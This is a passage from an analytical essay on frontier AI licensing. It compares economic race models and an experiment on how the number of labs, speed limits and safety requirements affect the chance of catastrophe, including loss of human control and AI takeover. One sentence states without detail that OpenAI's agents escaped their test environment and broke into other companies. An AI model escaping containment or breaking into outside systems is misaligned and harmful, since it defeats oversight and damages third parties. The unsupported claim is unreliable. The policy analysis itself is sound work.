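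This model leaves out safety, so there are no accidents and no firm can spend effort on testing instead of speed. It also treats the firms as identical, whereas a real licence would probably remove the weakest competitor, whose departure would change the leaders' behaviour least. Finally, it assumes that every firm decides whether to compete before spending anything. If five firms had already paid their 16, each would compare the new cost of 9 with the 16 it could still earn, and all five would stay. A licence therefore does more to keep new firms out than to make existing ones leave. In frontier AI, though, money already spent protects incumbents only briefly, because each new AI model needs another training run and the lab must decide again whether to compete.

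### Computing costs already exclude most entrants

A licence might add little to the already very high barriers to entry. Training a frontier model is expensive but each answer is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as more people use the model, which is an economy of scale. Korinek and Vipra also describe an economy of scope, because one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays without a separate training run for each. They reported that spending on computation for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. Newcomers also have to hire people away from the leaders and pay them extra to move.

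In the contest model, the number of firms that can compete is the square root of *V*/*F*, rounded down. Rising training costs reduce that number, and a growing market increases it. Korinek and Vipra recognised both effects and thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster. Market growth can outweigh the effect of a licence. If the prize *V* is 400 and the fixed cost *F* is 16, five firms can compete. If the prize rose to 1,600, ten could compete, and a licence that added 9 to the fixed cost would reduce that to eight.

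Since 2023, new labs have entered the market quickly, but mostly behind the leaders. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, Vipra and Korinek counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4, but GPT-4 was by then twenty months old, and passing it did not put a lab at the frontier. The four labs at the top of their ranking were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

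xAI had got there within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter, which is a large condition when the founder is Elon Musk. Other start-ups gave up their independence in all but name. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founders and most of its staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. A licence fee of a few tens of millions of dollars would hardly have deterred Musk, and no licence was needed to finish off Inflection.

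Goldstein and Salib dispute that training costs are a lasting barrier. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion, which is still small next to the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025. They add that catching up with the leading developers is far cheaper than leading. DeepSeek reported training V3, which was much better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib concede that this figure leaves out the research that made the run possible, but they answer that OpenAI had such costs too and that others can now copy the method. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months.

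The hypothetical $20 million compliance bill would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it is about four times what DeepSeek's run cost. The financial cost of a licence would therefore mainly burden companies that follow some months behind on small budgets, and would barely affect those spending enough to lead. Many of these followers are Chinese, and an American licence would not apply to them anyway.

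A licence could still greatly reduce the number of companies able to build a model that was at the frontier two years ago. At Epoch AI's rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $125 million in two years, and the same compliance bill would then add 16 per cent. This might help keep dangerous abilities away from careless developers. The compliance bill alone looks too small to reduce the number of companies racing for the lead, but refusals, revocations or a cap could do so.

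### Android apps after Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on how compliance costs affect entry in software comes from the market for apps. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, required app developers, among others, to get users' consent before processing their data and to let them see and delete it. Fines could reach 4 per cent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was larger. The GDPR did not require developers to get permission before launching an app.

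*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Every quarter the researchers queried the store for each app they knew of, and they found new ones through Google's suggestions of similar apps. They often discovered an app some months after its launch, which would have made recent entry look lower than it was, so they compared each quarter's new apps at the same age.

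More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and entry of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent. Entry began to fall before the law applied, while existing apps disappeared when it arrived. Economic theory would predict this difference, because a developer planning an app weighs the whole cost of building it against a guess at its revenue, whereas the owner of an existing app knows what it earns and has only the cost of compliance to consider. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already built.

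Kollnig and Binns (2022) sharply criticised the study in *Response*, published the same month. They pointed out that it had no control group and that Google was removing old and poor-quality apps at the time. On one day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect, more than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google Play. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, shrank by only about a tenth over the following quarters. Europe also brought in less than 18 per cent of Google Play's revenue, which makes it less likely that the law caused the loss of a third of the apps.

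The critique badly weakens the figure for exits. The figure for entry is more reliable, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's purge cannot have been the cause. But something else might have reduced new apps on both stores at once, and because the law covered any app with European users, there were few unaffected apps to use as a comparison.

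Most apps cost very little to make, so a legal bill can easily exceed everything else the developer spends. A frontier lab's legal bill is smaller than its other spending, so even if GDPR halved the entry of new apps, a licence should not be expected to halve the entry of new labs. Another finding of the study applies more readily to AI: the number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so discouraging those that seemed marginal also removed some that would have succeeded. It has also been hard to predict which AI labs would succeed. In 2017, as Goldstein and Salib recall, Google had the money and the computers and had just invented the design behind today's language models. A government handing out three licences that year might easily have passed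 over OpenAI, and Anthropic did not exist yet.

### Exempting small developers

Most current proposals apply only above some level of computing power, revenue or spending. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. In an interview with Lambert, Ball said this cost is hard to specify. A lab's accountants can reasonably disagree about whether to count failed trial runs or the salaries of the people who ran them.

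An exemption for developers below a spending threshold protects those who are content to stay small, and it should prevent most of the kind of damage that GDPR may have done to app developers. For a company that wants to rival the leaders, it only postpones the cost. Suppose a developer needs a licence, which costs $20 million, once it spends more than $100 million on a model. A start-up that spent $90 million on its last model is considering spending $110 million on the next, and expects the better model to bring in an extra $30 million. Growing would gain it $10 million if no licence were required, but the licence turns that gain into a $10 million loss, so the start-up stays below the threshold.

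A start-up that raises its spending straight from $90 million to $1 billion pays the same $20 million, about 2 per cent of the increase. The threshold therefore mainly hurts companies that grow step by step out of their own earnings. Those with a very rich backer can go far past it in one step, and some of the others may sell themselves to a licensed incumbent in a deal like Inflection's.

The effect of a fixed threshold also changes over time. Korinek and Vipra's figures show the computation used in frontier models growing 4.1-fold a year while spending on it grew 3.09-fold, so each unit got about 25 per cent cheaper annually. If that continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $24 million in five years, and a limit fixed in arithmetic operations would catch much smaller companies than its drafters intended. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because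 a model with the same abilities needs fewer operations and may fall below the limit. Regulators would have to keep adjusting the limit, and every developer near it would have an interest in where it was set.

Charging in proportion to spending avoids the sudden step. In the contest model, suppose the licence adds 25 per cent to the cost of effort and nothing to the fixed cost. Each of the five firms cuts its effort from 64 to 51.2, pays 64 for it including the charge, and still breaks even, so nobody leaves. A government could quite easily set licence fees this way. But testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't cost less when its developer is small, so somebody else, most likely the government, would have to pay whatever a small developer's fee didn't cover.

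## Why more competitors can mean less safety

The contest model in the last section left out safety. In some models where firms can trade safety for speed, extra competitors make a disaster more likely, but in others they don't. Much of the difference comes from whether any firm's carelessness can cause the disaster or only the winner's.

### When only the winner's AI is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team gets a random ability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

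The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team with ability 0.8 and safety 0.7 scores 0.1, so it loses to a weaker team with ability 0.6 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.2. The weaker team's AI then has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much the team minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, *µ*, measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. When *µ* is 1, going from the least able to the most able adds as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution. When *µ* is 4, it adds four times as much.

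Armstrong and colleagues first assumed that no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams lowers its safety *s* slightly. Its chance of winning rises by 1/*µ* for each unit of safety it gives up, however many rivals it has, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Its AI also becomes more likely to fail, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. That probability falls from a half with two teams to a fifth with five, while the gain from lowering safety stays the same. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or teams choose total safety if that figure is above 1.

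If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 80 per cent with five teams, 75 per cent with four, 67 per cent with three and 50 per cent with two. Going from five teams to four cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, while going from three to two cuts it by 17. On these figures, a licensing requirement that pushed one firm out of a crowded field would reduce the risk only slightly.

Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity among four teams helps exactly as much as removing two of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gave half its profit to causes that all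 the firms valued as highly as their own success, the effective enmity would halve, and no firm would have to leave. The promise would be hard to enforce by contract once one firm had become extremely rich and powerful.

### What rivals know about one another

In the second version of the model, each team knows only its own ability, and in the third it also knows the other teams' abilities. Armstrong and colleagues compared two teams with five. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 0.5.

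| What the teams know | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 4 | Five teams, *µ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Five teams are safer than two in only one row, when each team knows only its own ability and *µ* is 4. In this version only weak teams cut corners, because strong ones expect to win without doing so. A larger field makes a weak winner less likely, because at least one team will probably be strong. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once *µ* passes about 3.8, where the risk is about 5 per cent. If enmity is 1, this happens once *µ* passes about 7.3, where the risk is near 2.5 per cent. So extra teams help only where the danger is already fairly small. Armstrong and colleagues thought splitting up a team would be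 useful only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget what they knew about each other.

The version in which every team's ability is known seems closest to the situation in late 2026, because public rankings compare new models within days, although labs can still hide what they haven't released. In this version, the leader cuts its safety just enough that the second-place team would gain nothing by being less safe than the leader. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams are dangerous because they tend to narrow the lead, which averages a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth with five.

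In this model, once the teams' abilities are known, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its lead over the second team, so teams in third place and below have no effect. Suppose three teams have abilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60 per cent. If a licence removes the weakest team, the risk stays the same, but if it removes the second team, the lead grows to 0.6 and the leader chooses total safety. A costly licence would most likely drive out the weakest team. To reduce the risk, a government would have to shut down the leader's closest rival, which in November 2026 might have meant closing either Anthropic or OpenAI.

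When two teams are level, the formula gives the leader a safety level of zero, which is implausible for a real company. This result depends on the assumption that even the slightest lead guarantees a win. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu allowed luck to affect the outcome too. The race was then safer when competitors knew everyone's ability than when each knew only its own, except when a small lead was close to decisive. Competitors that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, while those that learn they are nearly level cut it drastically.

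### When any developer can cause the disaster

A second assumption, that the losers' AI never hurts anyone, does even more to make extra teams dangerous, because a team that expects to lose can be careless without consequences. In reality, an AI can do damage without winning the race. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into other companies during the race. Emery-Xu found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's.

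*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a disaster that depends entirely on the least careful developer. Each developer decides how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger in the competition, but past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. A developer that is stricter than the loosest one gives up strength without making anybody safer. All the developers therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the one that most wants to win determines how loose they can be.

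In this model, a single developer takes no risk. Risk is highest with two developers and falls with each one added after that, which is nearly the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' result. The more rivals a developer has, the less likely it is that a little extra strength will beat them all, so the developer is less tempted to take risks to gain it. The harm it risks hardly shrinks, because the catastrophe kills the developer however many others die with it. Polborn assumes that no developer values winning more than it fears the catastrophe, and he considers this assumption mild.

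In Polborn's numerical example, the risk of catastrophe with *N* developers is

1 / [1 + (*N*²/(*N* − 1)) × (1 + *π*/*N*)/(*απ*)]

where *π* is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and *α* measures how much a stronger AI improves the chance of winning. Polborn sets *π* at 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

| Developers | Risk if strength matters moderately (*α* = 3) | Risk if strength is close to decisive (*α* = 30) |
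|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |

These are the least risky outcomes the competitors can sustain. They could also all drop every restriction, and then none of them would gain by being the only careful one.

Cutting the field from four developers to two raises the risk in this table from 35 to 42 per cent. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues, the same cut lowered it from 75 to 50 per cent. The percentages depend on made-up values, so only the directions are worth comparing. In both models, a lone developer would have no competitive reason to take risks. But a licence is far more likely to leave two or three developers than one, and the models differ on whether cutting the field to that size raises or lowers the risk.

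Polborn's result also has a weakness, because it assumes that all the developers share one threshold. If one AI with a given set of restrictions is safe, they all are, so adding labs never adds chances of an accident. If each lab's risk were separate, the figures for *α* = 3 would give four labs with a 5.2 per cent risk each a 19 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, against 13 per cent for two labs at 6.7 per cent each. This is only a rough check, since the labs might choose differently if the risks were separate. Real risks are probably partly shared and partly separate. The leading labs train their models in similar ways and may share the same blind spots, but one lab can also make a mistake that the others don't, such as badly configuring a test environment.

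### Dividing a fixed pool between speed and safety

A year later, Polborn and two University of Chicago economists reached a much less favorable conclusion about having many competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Devoting resources to speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while devoting them to safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

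The industry's total resources are fixed. Splitting them among more firms leads the firms to spend more of them on speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and the conditional doom risk (the chance of catastrophe if somebody reaches AGI) goes up. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy.

The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms still race above that size. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

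An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 600 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. Building AGI is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40, and each firm would rather nobody did it. But suppose three rivals will carry on regardless. A firm that drops out expects to lose 120. If it stays in as one of four equals, its expected gain is a quarter of 80, or 20, so it expects to lose only 100. The same reasoning applies to all four firms, so they all stay in. A rule that bound every firm would let them stop. UChicago Harris suggests that this dilemma helps explain why some AI executives call for stronger regulation while investing billions in the technology.

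In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Extra resources reduce the conditional doom risk, the danger from AGI once it arrives, below the critical size but increase it above that size. This is probably because a firm with something to gain from AGI also has something to lose in a catastrophe, so it spends part of any extra resources on safety. When AGI is a bad bet for every firm, the main thing left to gain is getting there first, so extra resources probably go into speed.

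Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examined four kinds of policy and found that each can improve matters in some circumstances.

- **Consolidation** leaves fewer firms, which moves resources from speed to safety.
- **Resource limits**, such as a cap on computing power, help in crowded markets. With few firms a cap can backfire, because it takes away money that would have gone into safety.
- **Commitment devices** let a firm bind itself to moving slowly. If its rivals believe the promise they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.
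- **A cautious public entrant** is a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. It adds a competitor, but one that gives the private firms less reason to hurry.

Even in this model, safety depends on more than the number of firms, since adding the right sort of competitor, such as the public entrant, can make the race safer. The result on resource limits complicates the drafting of a licence. If a law reduced the number of labs below the critical size and also capped each lab's computing power, the two measures might work against each other. Dziuda favours combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. The government would then be helping to fund the companies it had just protected from competition. A regulator also can't easily tell whether the number of labs is above or below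 the critical size, which depends on how much firms expect to gain from AGI and how likely they think doom is. Nobody can measure either with much confidence.

The model's assumption that the pool of resources is fixed is the one most open to doubt. If licensing forced one of four labs to close, the other three might take over its chips and staff, as the model implies. But the chips could go to companies that use AI without developing it, or the researchers could move to a lab abroad. The size of the pool probably also depends on the race, since investors presumably back a lab partly because they think it might win. If the race were less intense, they might invest less, which would slow development further but leave each lab with less to spend on safety than the model suggests.

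### An experiment on falling behind

Models of this kind assume that people calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how people behaved. They recruited 471 volunteers online and analysed the decisions of 338, who played in pairs as two companies in a technology race.

In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players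 shared the prize. But each Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players in the 60 per cent group would earn 59 units each if both always chose Safe, and could expect only 27 each if both always chose Unsafe. But a single Unsafe choice was enough to win against a rival who always chose Safe, and the player who made it could expect 103 units.

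Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, whose members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. Players' general taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they acted in the race.

The finding in the title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned. Players tended to copy their opponents. After a player chose Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe in the next round were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, the figure was only 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance.

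The evidence about position in the race is weaker still. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, the player who was ahead seemed less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were more likely to choose it again. The data support the idea that people respond to recklessness with recklessness better than the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

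Every race had exactly two competitors, so neither finding shows how the number of competitors affects safety. Even if falling behind does make people reckless, having fewer competitors might not help. After a licence removes the developer in last place, another developer is last, and with two left, one is still behind unless they are tied. A wide lead that the follower has given up trying to close might help, as might some way for each company to check that the other is being careful. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment left out the hazard externality, the part of one developer's risk that falls on everybody else, which is the main reason to worry about a real race.

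### When second place is worth something

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers earn a reward for reaching AGI first. In today's AI market, though, several companies sell similar products, and a lab that releases an AI model a month late still finds customers.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this milder kind of race. Two firms each decide whether to release an AI now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release gets a larger market share, but the other can still enter. Releasing an AI reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one.

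If private testing is accurate, two firms that acted together would both wait. Competing firms may both release early instead, so a race to the bottom doesn't require a single winner. Such a race becomes more likely as the advantage of going first grows and as the two technologies become more alike. When the technologies are similar, a firm whose AI is safe will probably face a rival whose AI is also safe, which makes claiming customers first more valuable. Some firms would release early only because they fear missing out, and would wait if they were sure the other firm would too.

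Competition can also make firms too cautious. If testing is poor and the technologies are similar, each firm would like the other to release first and reveal whether the product is dangerous. Both may then hold back even when their joint profit would be higher if both released. As the probability that the AI is unsafe rises, competing firms in the model move from a race to the bottom to excessive waiting, and finally to releasing nothing, which they would also do without competition.

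Two competing firms can move faster or slower than they would if they acted as one, and a regulator can't tell which from the number of firms alone. The slower, more cautious outcome depends on a firm being able to survive its rival's mistake and learn from it. That assumption is reasonable when the mistake is a chatbot giving bad advice, but much less so when it is an AI escaping human control.

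### When customers pay for safety

In nearly all these models, safety makes a company slower or weaker. But a business that buys an AI system doesn't want it to insult customers or invent refund policies, and may pay extra for one that won't.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of demand. One AI provider sells access to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies using a chatbot that might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents and can reduce it with extra safety training. The provider can also train its model to be safer, which is profitable because it can then charge the agencies more.

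Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, whose losses partly offset its gain for the industry as a whole. Suppose there are three agencies, their services are fairly similar (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), and doubling the safety training data halves the cost of accidents. If the agencies pay for the last part of the training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that they would use about 1.5 times as much safety data as the industry would choose if it acted together.

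But more agencies don't always produce more safety. Each additional agency leaves the others with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. On the same assumptions, going from two agencies to four would lower the amount of safety data the agencies pay for by about 15 per cent. The provider, however, has more reason to invest when there are more agencies, because training the shared model once benefits all of them and the return grows with the number of customers. It still tends to invest too little, since it has to bargain for its fee and doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. Requiring a minimum level of safety raises investment in the model without removing any firms, though a very strict standard could make the provider leave the market.

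Tsoy left out catastrophic risks, including the accidents that frontier licensing is mainly meant to prevent. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a polite chatbot but very little reason to pay for a lower chance of a global disaster, because almost all of the benefit would go to other people. Demand for ordinary safety isn't guaranteed either. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects users' demand for safety and security to depend on how companies make money from AI.

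The competition in Tsoy's model is also among the firms that *buy* AI, and there is only one developer. A licence for frontier developers would not apply to the travel agencies, but it could give the remaining developers more bargaining power over fees. In the model, a provider with more bargaining power invests more in safety because it keeps more of what the agencies save. But an agency unhappy with its chatbot's safety would have fewer developers to turn to.

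## Fewer developers compared with a limit on speed

A government that wants a slower race could issue fewer licences or write a speed limit into every licence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options in one model. In its model, going from three racing labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. A speed limit on all three lowers it to 6 per cent, or to 47 per cent if the limit may delay AI by at most a year. The 75 per cent is an assumption, so the comparisons matter more than the figures.

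### Research shares and a shared danger

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, which is somewhat beyond AGI. Each lab divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among making models more capable, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent. The lab chooses only its *research share*, the percentage used to make models more capable, and keeps it constant throughout. A higher share shortens the takeoff, but with diminishing returns. Halving the share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 22.1.

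The catastrophe is a loss of human control over AI. Any lab can cause it, and every lab then loses what it stood to gain. Each month that a dangerous model exists adds to the risk, and so does each step to a stronger model, however slowly the lab takes it. Safety research reduces both risks, and a year of it cuts all later risk by nearly two thirds. Slower development gives safety research more time before the strongest models arrive but prolongs exposure to existing ones, so delay is worthwhile only if the first effect is larger.

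The labs compete for a commercial prize. Finishing early improves a lab's chances of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that tie with each other wins 55 per cent of the time. Every lab also has an ordinary business worth a third of the prize, which it keeps if it loses.

### What a lab wants in return for waiting

Gan calls the danger removed by one more month of delay the *value of a month*, or *V*. He measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. When every lab has a research share of 50 per cent, *V* is 8.3 per cent a month. If they all took one month longer, *H* would fall by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent. *V* shrinks as labs slow down, because there is less danger left to remove.

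A lab weighs three things when deciding whether to finish a month sooner. Suppose there are three labs, the prize is worth 3, and each lab's ordinary business is worth 1.

1. **Danger.** Each lab causes a third of the total hazard, so one lab's extra speed raises the total by *V*/3.
2. **Waiting.** Money that arrives a month sooner is worth 0.25 per cent more.
3. **The prize.** A month's head start raises the lab's chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05. The lab's expected winnings are 3 × 1/3 + 1 = 2, so this is a gain of 2.5 per cent.

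The lab does better by finishing sooner whenever *V*/3 is less than 2.75 per cent, so it will accept another month of delay only if *V* is at least 8.3 per cent.

With *N* labs, let *r* be the monthly discount rate and *κ* the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates (0.075 here, which means that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5). Let *π* be the prize's share of everything the labs could earn. If the prize is *Π* and each ordinary business is worth *B*, then *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*). A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*², and as a fraction of what the lab expects to earn this is worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Adding *r*, and multiplying by *N* because the lab counts only one *N*th of the danger, gives the hurdle for one more month of delay:

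*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

A *common rule* is one limit on speed that binds every lab. If all the labs finish a month later, none falls behind the others and one of them still wins the prize. Together they bear the whole of *V* and give up only *r*, so they accept the delay whenever *V* is at least 0.25 per cent. The threshold for a lab racing against two others is 33 times as high.

| Labs | Prize share *π* | One lab's gain from finishing a month sooner | Part of its own danger it counts | Hurdle for one more month |
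|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 2.5% | 1/2 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.8% | 1/3 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 2.7% | 1/4 | 10.6% |

Each new lab brings an ordinary business that adds to the total at stake, so the prize share falls as labs are added. A lab's gain from speed therefore hardly changes between two labs and four. The hurdle doubles over the same range because each lab ignores more of the danger it causes. With a single lab, the formula gives *r*, the same as under a common rule.

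### The results side by side

| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, one of which slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
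| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the fifth lab does not lower the risk, because four labs already put everything into the race except the 5 per cent they must reserve for safety. Removing the fourth lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, and removing the third lowers it by 22.

In this version of the model, the total danger depends on how fast the labs go, not on how many there are. Cutting the field from three labs to two therefore produces the same delay and the same risk as writing a research share of 11 per cent into three licences, but the licences would leave customers with a third supplier. A regulator could also set the share at 9 or 5 per cent, which gives it finer control than changing the number of labs.

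Reducing the reward for speed works about as well as removing a competitor. If arriving early had half as much influence on who wins, three labs would cut their research to 8 per cent and the risk would be 49 per cent. Cutting the prize to a third of its size would have almost the same effect.

In the longest takeoff in the table, the research share is only 0.06 per cent, which is close to a halt, but the labs still finish because their computing power keeps doubling. After 69 months they have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, so even that tiny share exceeds all the computing power they began with. Gan assumes that investors would keep paying for this growth under a rule that kept almost all of it out of capability research. The common rule is the one that would suit the labs best. It does not account for harm to others, which might justify going even slower, or for customers who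 would like better models sooner.

### Where the 75 per cent comes from

Gan took the main inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, sets out ways to slow AI development. The group imagined three frontier companies, a takeoff of 1.5 years at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover. In that scenario, the chance would fall to about 40 per cent if outside assessors capped each company's risk. The group said it was highly uncertain and gave these numbers "for the sake of example".

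Gan also assumed that three racing labs would have a research share of 50 per cent, and set the contest's sensitivity to produce it. The row for three labs therefore reflects the starting assumptions, and only the other rows are results of the model. Half is a plausible share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 per cent of Anthropic's in 2025. These figures include some safety work. Fitting the model to a research share of 25 per cent instead gives a risk from racing of 66 per cent, and fitting it to 75 per cent gives a risk of 79 per cent.

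### When one lab slows down alone

If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06 per cent share alone, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of the one the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. Most of it comes from the lab's own restraint, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if the rivals had not reacted.

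Milder restraint does little better. With one lab at 10 per cent research, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three labs did the same. A shared promise would not solve the problem unless somebody enforced it. At the slow pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 per cent, far less than the 8.3 per cent each lab wants in return for waiting, so each would gain by speeding up again.

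### Safety requirements without a speed limit

A licence could instead require more safety research and leave each lab free to choose its speed. Requiring every lab to use 10 per cent of its computing power for safety, up from 5, would lower the risk from 75 to 67.5 per cent. But the labs would raise their research share from 50 to 59 per cent. When development is safer, a month of delay removes less danger, so labs are less willing to wait.

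Gan measured this offset by making safety research 25 per cent more productive. The risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their old pace, but it falls only to 66 per cent because they speed up. Across the larger improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. He applies the argument to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement for AI companies that calls for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

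Safety requirements still work, and a strict one compares well with removing a lab. If three racing labs must each spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, the risk is 54 per cent, almost the same as with two labs making the usual safety effort. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the three labs also finish in about 16 months instead of nearly 28, which matters if a foreign rival is close. However, they put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. Real companies would not do that because they need revenue, but the model leaves out income from customers during the takeoff. Adding a common limit on speed to the same safety requirement reduces the risk to 4 per cent.

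### If every lab published everything

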